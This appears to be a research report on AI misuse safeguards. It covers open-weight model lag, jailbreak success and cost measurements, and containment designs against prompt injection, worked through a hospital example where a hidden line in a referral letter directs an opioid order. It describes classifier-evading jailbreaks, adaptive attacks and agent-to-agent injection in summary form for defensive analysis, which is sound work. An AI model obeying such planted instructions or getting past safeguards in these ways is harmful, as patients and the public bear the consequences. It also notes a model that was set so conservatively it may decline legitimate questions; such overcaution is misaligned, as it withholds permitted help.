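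The protection one developer's safeguards give against misuse therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Researchers measure this lag by finding when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, and the research group Epoch AI each used an index of general ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and AISI looked only at cybersecurity. A post called *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with private ones.

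| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best US open-weight model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity (GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 4–7 months |
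| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Three to seven months is a reasonable summary of the lag, but the real lag may be longer. Open-weight models do worse on private questions, perhaps because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

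Open-weight models' lag behind closed models in cybersecurity has not closed steadily. AISI put it at six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026. That month, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was still well behind in tests by AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3's successor, whose weights were released in November, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held.

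AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders of computer systems can use the best closed models before attackers have anything similar. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders first. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By September, they judged that an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind had arrived. A closed model's safeguards against cyber misuse can therefore give defenders some months to prepare, but whether that is enough depends on how quickly a hospital or utility can fix its systems.

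### What a jailbroken model can still do

Safeguards might still help if breaking them made the model less capable. Earlier studies found that complicated jailbreaks, which give the model extra work, could make its answers much worse, an effect known as the jailbreak tax. Anthropic had relied on a similar finding as one reason for reassurance. Nikolić and colleagues, who formally defined the tax in 2025, tried eight attacks on Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the loss in performance ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%.

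Its own researchers revised that view in May 2026. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and Opus 4.5 and 4.6). Most came from experienced red-teamers who had developed them against working safeguards. The models answered five sets of multiple-choice questions on biology and other sciences, which tested factual recall, laboratory planning and difficult reasoning. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, as a careful attacker would.

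The loss is measured relative to the model's normal score, so a model that drops from 60% of questions right to 40% when jailbroken has lost a third of its performance. Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% on average, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost only 7.7%. On four of the five tests, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 came within a few percentage points of Opus 4.5 without a jailbreak, so an attacker lost roughly one model generation of capability.

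Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so this average alone doesn't describe a successful attack on a deployed model. But one of them, an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking published by Davies and colleagues, evaded the classifier on 92% to 100% of exchanges across the three protected models, in a test with 25 harmful biology requests. It reduced each model's performance by less than 5%, and that of Opus 4.6 at maximum effort by only 2%. The next-best attack evaded the classifier 84% of the time on two of the models and reduced performance by 10% to 14%. Zhu and colleagues scored single exchanges, so their experiment doesn't show whether account monitoring would have detected somebody developing the attack.

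The researchers conclude that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, should not count on jailbreaks making a frontier model much less capable. Earlier findings of a large loss in capability were sound, but they came from weaker models and mostly from attacks by academics, and the loss shrinks as models get better at handling complicated instructions.

The evidence is weaker for long, difficult tasks. Across all five models, jailbreaks lowered performance by 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary experiment where a version of Opus 4.6 worked as an agent, some of the jailbreaks lowered performance by 40% on average. The study also covers only one family of models and uses harmless questions in place of dangerous ones. A jailbroken model is probably better at answering questions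 than at working independently. But an attacker with open weights may not need a jailbreak, and Nikolić and colleagues found that retraining the model was one of the methods that barely reduced performance.

### More capable models and worse breaches

In 2024, a jailbroken model could give bad advice about breaking into a computer, but now it can do much of the work involved. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the period between a software maker publishing a security fix and users receiving it. The model GLM-5.3 used published fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacker could read files and steal saved passwords once a user loaded a web page. If that user worked in a hospital, the attacker might then be able to log in to some of its services as a member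 of staff.

The trend in biology is similar. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. People used to need an experienced colleague for this kind of practical help.

A steady lag is therefore not reassuring if frontier models keep improving. AISI finds that open-weight models are about as far behind as before but can do considerably more. If they remain three to seven months behind, they will match today's best closed models by the middle of 2027, even if nobody breaks the closed models' safeguards.

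More capable models also help defenders, as developers argue about their own, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can benefit defenders too. The potential harm from one breach grows with capability, but whether total harm grows depends on whether attackers or defenders make better use of the models. Defenders must install their fixes on every vulnerable machine, because an attacker needs only one that they missed.

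### Replies to the argument

Many would-be attackers are unskilled and not very persistent, but safeguards can't rely on this once a skilled person publishes a jailbreak that others can copy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request, so even its weak safeguards would stop somebody who asked once and gave up, but its public jailbreak needed about 15 minutes and no particular expertise. Stronger safeguards that take an expert many hours to defeat should stop far more people. Attackers' limited skill and persistence is therefore a good argument for the safeguards on closed models, as long as nobody has published such a jailbreak.

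Defenders of current safeguards also point out that information is not the only barrier to harm. Somebody who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and may get caught while acquiring them. The barrier is lower in cybersecurity because a working exploit is most of what an attacker needs, though the attacker still has to find a vulnerable target and avoid detection. The simulated networks in AISI's July tests had no active defenders, so success on them doesn't prove that a model could succeed against a well-run utility. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* quotes the 2026 safety report as saying that nobody had reported an attack that was autonomous from start to finish. But that was in February, and two months later AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has ever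 measured.

The most important reply is that one developer's weak safeguards don't justify others weakening theirs, just as pharmacies should still check prescriptions if one of them sells poison to anyone who asks. Safeguards on the most capable model keep its most dangerous abilities from attackers until an open-weight model has them. If every developer dropped its safeguards because a competitor's were weak, attackers would have those abilities immediately.

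This reply shows that strong safeguards are worth having, but that doesn't contradict the critics' claim that they are not enough to protect a hospital from outside attack. A hospital should assume that some attackers will have a capable model without working safeguards, no matter which supplier the hospital chooses.

A hospital does benefit directly from choosing a well-defended model for its own assistant. An attacker who plants an instruction in a referral letter needs it to work on the model the hospital uses, and a weaker model elsewhere is useful only for practice.

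## The case that the surrounding system decides

Even a well-defended model will sometimes follow a planted instruction or get a dose wrong. People who hold the third position accept this and build the surrounding system so that the model's failures can't do serious harm, an approach they call containment.

Developers of safeguards try to make failures rarer, while designers of containment ask what would happen if the model did exactly what an attacker wanted. David C judges the impact of prompt injection on a model that can use other software by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to that software. By this reasoning, a model that can order any drug for any patient is dangerous even if it is hard to fool, because one successful attack could cause serious harm. A model that can only draft letters is fairly safe to deploy, even if attackers can easily fool it.

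### Why prompt injection persists

A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so David C compares it to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with less authority than the program tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C considers a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", which means an organisation can reduce the risk but not remove it.

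Developers have tried detecting prompt injections, training models to put genuine instructions first, and marking which parts of a prompt are data. David C says all of these try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. Filters that look for known phrases are especially weak, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

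Models have since become much better at ignoring planted instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that such instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time against an agent with no added defence. But those attacks were fixed in advance. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against attacks that adapted to earlier results. One filter, PIGuard, stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but adaptive attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, adaptive attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time. Both models are older and smaller, so these rates don't carry over to a model like GPT-6 Astra, but the filter's perfect score on fixed attacks clearly overstated the protection it gave.

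Attackers can also plant false data instead of instructions. In the *Agent Data Injection* tests, false data misled the undefended agent 49.1% of the time. Teaching a model to ignore instructions in documents doesn't solve this, because the false data may contain none. A forged letter can fool a human clerk in the same way, so an organisation also needs a way to check where its information comes from.

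### A hidden line in a referral letter

Suppose a hospital has an assistant that reads referral letters, looks up patients' records and orders drugs. A letter asks for treatment of a chest infection, but somebody has hidden a line in it telling the assistant to also order a large supply of a strong opioid. Without containment, the attack works whenever the model follows that line, because the pharmacy receives what looks like a normal hospital order.

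**Least privilege** means giving the assistant only the access it needs for its task. The hospital could let it open one patient's record at a time and order only common antibiotics. The hidden line then can't cause an opioid order, though it might still cause an order for the wrong antibiotic. CISA's preference for keeping AI systems out of control networks follows the same principle.

A hospital could easily give an AI assistant too much access by letting it use a doctor's login. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent is authorised to take. David C recommends a stricter rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing somebody's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, the assistant couldn't order drugs while reading a stranger's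 letter, because the hospital wouldn't let the stranger order them.

**The rule of two** comes from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). In any one session, an agent may have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes input that an attacker could have written.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. The referral assistant has all three. The hospital could accept letters only from verified senders, which would keep out the hidden line unless somebody had taken over a sender's account. It could also let the assistant prepare orders but not send them, so the opioid order would wait for a clinician to review it. Removing access to patient records would technically satisfy the rule, but the assistant would then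 be of little use.

**Separating planning from untrusted data** is the idea behind CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. An ordinary agent reads the letter and then decides what to do. With CaMeL, the decision comes first. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the parts, which would handle the letter like this:

1. A planning model sees only the clinician's request, for example to order the antibiotic that the letter recommends. It writes a short program: read the letter, find the drug and dose, place one order.
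2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the letter and extracts the drug and dose.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it.
4. Before the software places the order, it checks the order and its labels against a policy, which allows or denies it.

The hidden line reaches only the second model, which can't add another order to the program. But the line might make that model report the opioid as the recommended drug, which the program would then order. Only the policy can prevent this, for instance by refusing any opioid whose name came from a letter. Without policies, CaMeL only reduced the success rate of false-data attacks from 49.1% to 25.0% in the *Agent Data Injection* tests. The researchers also found that data could lose its labels when the second model extracted it, and so get past the policies. Programmers can fix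 this fault, which is in the implementation rather than the idea.

**Fixed limits outside the model** apply however the model reached its decision. The hospital's pharmacy software could reject every opioid order from the assistant, every dose above a set maximum, and every drug that conflicts with an allergy in the patient's record. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a general version of such limits. The agent can only propose an action, and a policy engine must approve the exact request. Only a separate program can carry out the action, and it first checks that the request hasn't changed since approval. If a manipulated agent switched to another patient after approval, the program would reject the order.

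In one set of tests with GPT-4o-mini, this design cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.6%, while the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. Rejected requests are also a useful warning, and David C recommends logging failed actions because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. But fixed limits stop only what somebody thought to forbid. For example, an order for a normal dose of a common antibiotic would probably pass every check even if the patient didn't need it.

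**Human approval** means a clinician releases or rejects each order. The clinician should notice an opioid ordered for a chest infection but may miss a wrong antibiotic. If the screen shows only the assistant's summary, the hidden line may have altered that too, so the clinician could be checking the order against the attacker's version of the letter. The check is much stronger if the screen shows the letter itself, next to an allergy list taken directly from the patient's record.

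### What containment costs

CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences that Ma and colleagues tested, but it also reduced usefulness more than any other on four of their five models. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) compared CaMeL with Progent, a simpler design that restricts which tools an agent may use.

| | CaMeL | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked | 99.3% | 88.4% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 31.0% | 93.7% |
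| Time per run | 26.6 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

*Agent-Sentry* had a reason to show CaMeL at its worst, because it presents a rival defence. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL and found much the same trade-off. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but its usefulness collapsed. With policies off, 138 of 141 attacks of one kind succeeded against one of the models.

The loss of usefulness from such defences will probably shrink. In tests by Ma and colleagues, Progent and another design called ROPE lowered the completion rate for harmless tasks by no more than seven percentage points. Adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 7.7% of the time with Progent and 52.4% of the time with no defence. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a system, Randori, with near-perfect security and no loss of usefulness. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that their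 extended version of CaMeL reduced usefulness less with more capable models, and only modestly with the strongest.

One drawback may be harder to remove. A planner that can't see the letter can handle a request to order a named drug at a named dose, but it can't properly plan for a request to do whatever the letter recommends, because the right steps depend on the letter's contents. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, found that most can't support tasks of this kind.

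Open-ended requests are also the most dangerous. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they left to the document. On an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user let the document determine the action, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two more precise kinds of request. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, one of the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation also involved an open-ended request, in which a document directed a payment.

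This is a serious problem for the referral assistant, because the purpose of a referral letter is to ask the hospital to do something. The hospital wants the assistant to act on the genuine doctor's request and ignore the attacker's. If both are medically plausible, no rule for separating instructions from data will distinguish them. The hospital has to verify the sender or have someone ask the referring doctor.

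Containment can also fail when one contained system passes information to another. Suppose one assistant reads the letters and passes a summary to a second, which places the orders. Each may have its own CaMeL protection, but the second treats the summary as a trusted instruction, even though part of it came from an untrusted letter. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three protected agents handling job applications. Text planted in a database led the last agent to email applicants' details to an outsider.

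The proposed remedy is to keep instructions and untrusted data in separate channels whenever one agent calls another. In wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0% with the new version that separates the channels. The new version made little difference in these tests, but people choose CaMeL because it is supposed to guarantee that untrusted text can't change an agent's plan. A hospital that connects products from several suppliers would lose that guarantee unless all the products track where their data came from.

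### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah began letting an AI system write first prescriptions for acne. The New York company Nolla Health runs the service through an app. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the app prescribes topical treatments for mild to moderate acne only and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and the app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes.

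Nolla plans to reduce physicians' involvement in three stages, which ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians separately approve each prescription before the patient receives it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
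| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or escalation | Not stated |

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state and must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and covers only the services in Nolla's approved proposal, and every party must sign any change to that proposal. Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause. The agreement states that Utah is not endorsing the technology.

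The restriction to topical acne treatments probably does more for safety than the reviews. If the app misreads a photograph, the patient gets an unsuitable skin treatment, which is much less likely to cause serious injury than a wrong dose of insulin. Someone who tricked the app could obtain only acne treatments. The containment argument is most convincing here because the outcome doesn't depend much on how robust the model is. But the restriction also means that the pilot can't show whether AI could safely prescribe more dangerous drugs.

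The safety targets are looser than they may sound. An agreement rate of 95% allows five disputed prescriptions in every 100. In the first stage, physicians judge prescriptions that the AI has already written, so they may sometimes agree out of deference. A few hundred patients are too few to reveal a serious reaction that affects one in several thousand. In the third stage, the monthly sample has a 90% chance of missing a wrong prescription that causes no reported problem.

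An earlier Utah pilot caused more controversy. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes the work as routine renewals that follow guidelines. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) disagreed, arguing that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions with other drugs, and that patients could otherwise stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

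Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They strongly recommended suspending the pilot, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports. The board also objected that it had not been consulted beforehand. The underlying disagreement is whether renewing a prescription is paperwork or a medical decision. If the board is right, limiting the AI to renewals reduces the risk less than the state supposed, because an unsuitable drug can do harm even if a doctor first prescribed it.

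### The limits of human approval

Several of these designs end with a person approving what the model proposes. Meta acknowledges that this can fail because users may confirm a warning without thinking. It also expects human approval to be disruptive or ineffective for some agents that work in the background.

Suppose the referral assistant proposes 300 orders a day and one in 1,000 is dangerously wrong. The clinician sees a bad order about once every three days. Checking all 300 at 20 seconds each takes 100 minutes a day. A busy clinician who has found almost nothing wrong will be tempted to check faster, and may start to assume the assistant knows something they don't.

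Clinicians may check a better model's work less carefully, which would offset some of the improvement. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant gets 100 out of 100,000 orders dangerously wrong and a clinician catches 90% of those errors, so ten reach patients. If a new model makes only ten such errors, but the clinician trusts it more and catches only half, five reach patients. The model makes 90% fewer dangerous errors, but the number reaching patients falls by only half. Some clinicians would stay more alert than this, but a hospital can't assume that its patients will get the full benefit of a better model.

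The hospital could ask clinicians for approval less often. Routine orders within fixed limits could go through automatically, and clinicians would review only unusual ones, such as a high dose or a drug that the patient has never taken. They would then have fewer cases and more reason to expect a problem in each. But nobody would check a harmful order that stayed within the limits, and an attacker who knew the limits could design an order to fit them.

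### Harm that containment does not reach

Containment restricts what a model can do, but that isn't enough to make the model safe in a hospital, because what it writes can also cause harm. Meta says its rule of two doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes or false information in its answers. An assistant that can't order anything can still leave a drug allergy out of a patient's summary. If a doctor relies on the summary and prescribes that drug, the patient suffers the same injury as if the assistant had ordered it.

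Containment also doesn't protect a hospital from people who misuse models elsewhere, and Meta explicitly excludes the help AI gives attackers from its rule. Against an extortion gang with an open-weight model, the hospital has to rely on ordinary security, such as installing software fixes quickly, keeping backups and separating its networks. Someone who wants help making a biological weapon doesn't need to use a hospital's systems, so only the developer's safeguards apply.

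## How robust the leading models measure

Containment does not prevent some harms, so the models' own resistance to attack still matters. Independent testers have found large improvements since 2024, but only in some models and for some kinds of misuse, and the results are worse when the attacker can keep trying.

### From minutes to hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied more than 30 frontier systems by late 2025. The time its expert needed to break safeguards against biological misuse rose fortyfold, from minutes to hours, partly because the earlier jailbreak was already public and the later one had to be developed. A novice might also have managed the earlier attack, but AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its expert to develop one like the later attack. The time an unskilled attacker needs may therefore have risen more than fortyfold, at least until someone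 publishes the new jailbreak.

The time an attack takes depends on the attacker, and Davies calls it a "pretty rough metric". It is more useful for comparing models that the same team has attacked. His team needed about 30 minutes for some providers' latest models and about five hours for others. AISI also found gaps within single categories of misuse, where models answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak.

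AISI has also measured the weak link between capability and robustness that Davies described. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how often attacks from the competition it ran with Gray Swan succeeded against them. The R² was 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness. AISI points out that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it can interpret inputs that the weaker program monitoring it can't. A hospital therefore can't assume that upgrading to a more capable model will give it better protection against attacks.

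### The price of a reusable jailbreak

In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. Unlike AISI, FAR.AI names the models in its comparisons.

Timm and colleagues started with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three carry the harmful request, and the other 44 strengthen, disguise or follow up on it. The blocks can form more than 100 million attacks. FAR.AI tested 1,500 of them: 1,000 that a computer assembled at random and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together.

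FAR.AI tested whether attacks could get models to answer 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber). To limit costs, it tested the attacks in three rounds. An attack first had to work on at least half of eight requests in a domain, and then on at least half of another 24. Attacks that passed both rounds were tried on all 72 requests in the domain, and FAR.AI called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of them.

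| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, even though the expert hadn't tailored them to any particular model. Expert guidance mostly made attacks more effective where random ones already worked. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks for two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the strong results for Anthropic and OpenAI aren't limited to one release. From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks among the expert-guided attacks fell from ten to zero in biology but stayed about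 the same or rose in the other four domains.

FAR.AI spent roughly $58 on random attacks against Grok 4.5 for each of the 63 universal jailbreaks it found, which implies a total of about $3,700. The $58 isn't a market price. An attacker would need FAR.AI's toolkit to match that cost, though one with more expertise could find many more jailbreaks.

Dividing the total cost in this way also counts near-copies of one jailbreak as separate finds. FAR.AI therefore made a second estimate, which adjusts for near-copies and assumes the attacker needs only one jailbreak. The attacker tests each candidate in turn on eight requests, checks the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first success. The estimated cost is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. Neither range includes biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for either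 model.

Both methods rank the models in the same order, but they rank the domains differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists cybersecurity as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak found. By the second method, cybersecurity is the most expensive of Grok's four vulnerable domains, at $206. The $24 figure is therefore weak evidence that Grok is especially poorly defended in cybersecurity.

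The bound of more than $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol relies on a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three, because FAR.AI had no successes to divide by. After *n* attempts with no success, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. For 1,000 random attacks that is 0.3%, so someone searching at random should expect to try at least 333 before finding a universal jailbreak.

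If FAR.AI had tried twice as many attacks and still found nothing, the bound would have roughly doubled without any change in the models. The bound depends on the size of FAR.AI's search as well as the strength of the safeguards, so it can't be used to tell which of the two models is harder to break. A cost of $14,000 wouldn't deter a government or a large criminal gang. An attacker might spend far more than that and still find nothing, but might also do better with another kind of attack.

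FAR.AI excluded adaptive attacks, the kind most likely to work on these two models, because running them across so many requests would have been too expensive. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. The test also covered only chat, not agents, and didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

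### When the attacker can try again

The clearest measurement of how much retrying helps an attacker comes from two small, older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) first tested them with a fixed set of 300 harmful prompts, then had another language model try to elicit the same 300 behaviours, with up to ten attempts at each. The attack success rate was 8 to 40 percentage points higher in the second test, across both models and four levels of defence.

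| Defence on Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed prompts | Up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% |
| User's text marked as data | 20.3% | 56.7% |
| Layered defence | 9.7% | 45.0% |

The strongest defence had the largest proportional rise, more than fourfold. On one of the two models, the results from the fixed prompts also put two of the defences in the wrong order, so a buyer relying on those results would have picked the weaker one.

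Most of the rise came from having more attempts. The attacker's first attempt did about as well as the fixed prompts, and an attacker that couldn't see Qwen's replies still got past the layered defence on 41 of 100 sampled behaviours. Limiting repeated attempts could therefore help a developer much more than hiding information about why the model refused, which would help only a little.

However, retrying helps an attacker less than it would if the attempts were independent. If each attempt had an independent 9.7% chance, at least one of ten would succeed about 64% of the time, but Bayoumi and colleagues measured 45%. Some requests seem to stay difficult no matter how often the attacker tries. These percentages don't apply to current frontier models, which have far stronger safeguards, but the reasons for distrusting a fixed test still do.

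Even when testers don't retry attacks, the result depends heavily on which attacks they choose. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks and ran them all on ten models. On average, the attacks succeeded 29.5% of the time against GPT-5.1, but individual rates ranged from 0% for six attacks to 94% for another. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B had a much lower average of 9.1%, yet one attack succeeded 82% of the time. A tester who left out that attack would have reported that the model was very robust.

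These models are also old now. Some of the zeros may come from imperfect reproductions of the attacks. When Fang and colleagues compared their reproductions with the results in the original papers, the average difference was close to zero, but individual attacks did up to 16 points worse or 20 points better. Still, errors of that size can't explain a spread of 94 points.

The most detailed evidence on recent frontier models comes from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. It tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests, from cybercrime and child exploitation to misinformation and copyright infringement. An open-weight model without safeguards wrote the attacks. In one type, it used the target's replies to decide what to try next. In another, it rewrote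 each request to be persuasive and sent it once. Franco also tested fixed disguises for the requests on the two older models.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion and search combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Fixed disguises hardly ever worked in about 47,000 attempts on each model, while adaptive search worked on between 5% and 9% of requests.

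Fable 5.1 did worse than the model it replaced, with a combined rate of 8.19% compared with 2.72%. About two thirds of the increase came from the persuasive rewrites, which gave the attacker only one attempt, so most of the decline does not reflect weaker resistance to persistent attackers. Fable 5.1 seems to have become easier to persuade with a plausible reason for asking.

The size of the decline is uncertain because Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, and a better attacker would raise the success rate even if the safeguards hadn't changed. Franco argues that a better attacker would have raised the rates for both types of attack by similar proportions. Instead, persuasion succeeded about 18 times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, and adaptive search less than twice as often. Fable 5.1 also resisted adaptive search better than Fable 5 did on child-safety requests.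 The new attacker alone therefore probably doesn't explain the decline, but nobody has rerun the test on Fable 5 with the newer attacker.

Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under adaptive search came largely from declining to engage. Fable 5 replied to only 56.1% of the attack prompts, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1 and 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts each model answered, adaptive search succeeded at almost the same rate on Fable 5 (9.7%) and Opus 4.8 (10.1%). Not answering a harmful request is a good outcome for preventing misuse. The result is less impressive if the model also doesn't answer a toxicologist's legitimate question, and Anthropic had set Fable 5's safeguards conservatively at launch.

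FAR.AI looked for a single attack that works on at least 75% of the requests in a domain and found none for Fable 5. Franco counted every request on which some attack worked and recorded 620 harmful answers from the same model. These results are compatible because a model can answer a few harmful requests in a hundred without having a universal jailbreak. The two also used different requests, and many of Franco's concerned fraud, hate speech or manipulation, which are outside FAR.AI's five domains. In cybersecurity, which both tested, Franco's combined rate was 0.28% for Fable 5, 1.17% for Fable 5.1 and 9.24% for Opus 4.8.

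Biology, the domain with the best record, looks less secure in a test by the network and security company Cisco. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco's researchers got biological weapons information from major chatbots within five turns of conversation. No model resisted fully, and the researchers' highest success rate was 88%. The test is a reason not to treat biology as solved, though getting one answer is much easier than finding a jailbreak that works throughout the domain.

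### Scores from late 2026

Newer models have replaced most of the models FAR.AI tested. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers several of the replacements. Its scores for chemical and biological misuse measure the chance that an attacker breaks a model's safeguards in one attempt, using either a single message or a longer conversation. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

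| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gray Swan's score of 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra's biology safeguards measures how often a single attempt breaks them, so it is most useful for comparing models with each other. If attempts were independent, at least one in ten tries would succeed about a quarter of the time. The real figure is probably lower, for the same reason that simple multiplication failed in Bayoumi's experiment, and OpenAI might also suspend the attacker's account.

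Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, has no chemical or biological score on the tracker's front page. Fable 5's good results are not a reliable substitute, because results can change a lot between minor versions, as they did from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people attack anonymous models. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which broke a model. The rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke any model, and they averaged more than 130 breaks each. Some of the others may hardly have tried, but much of the danger seems to come from a skilled minority and anyone who can copy them.

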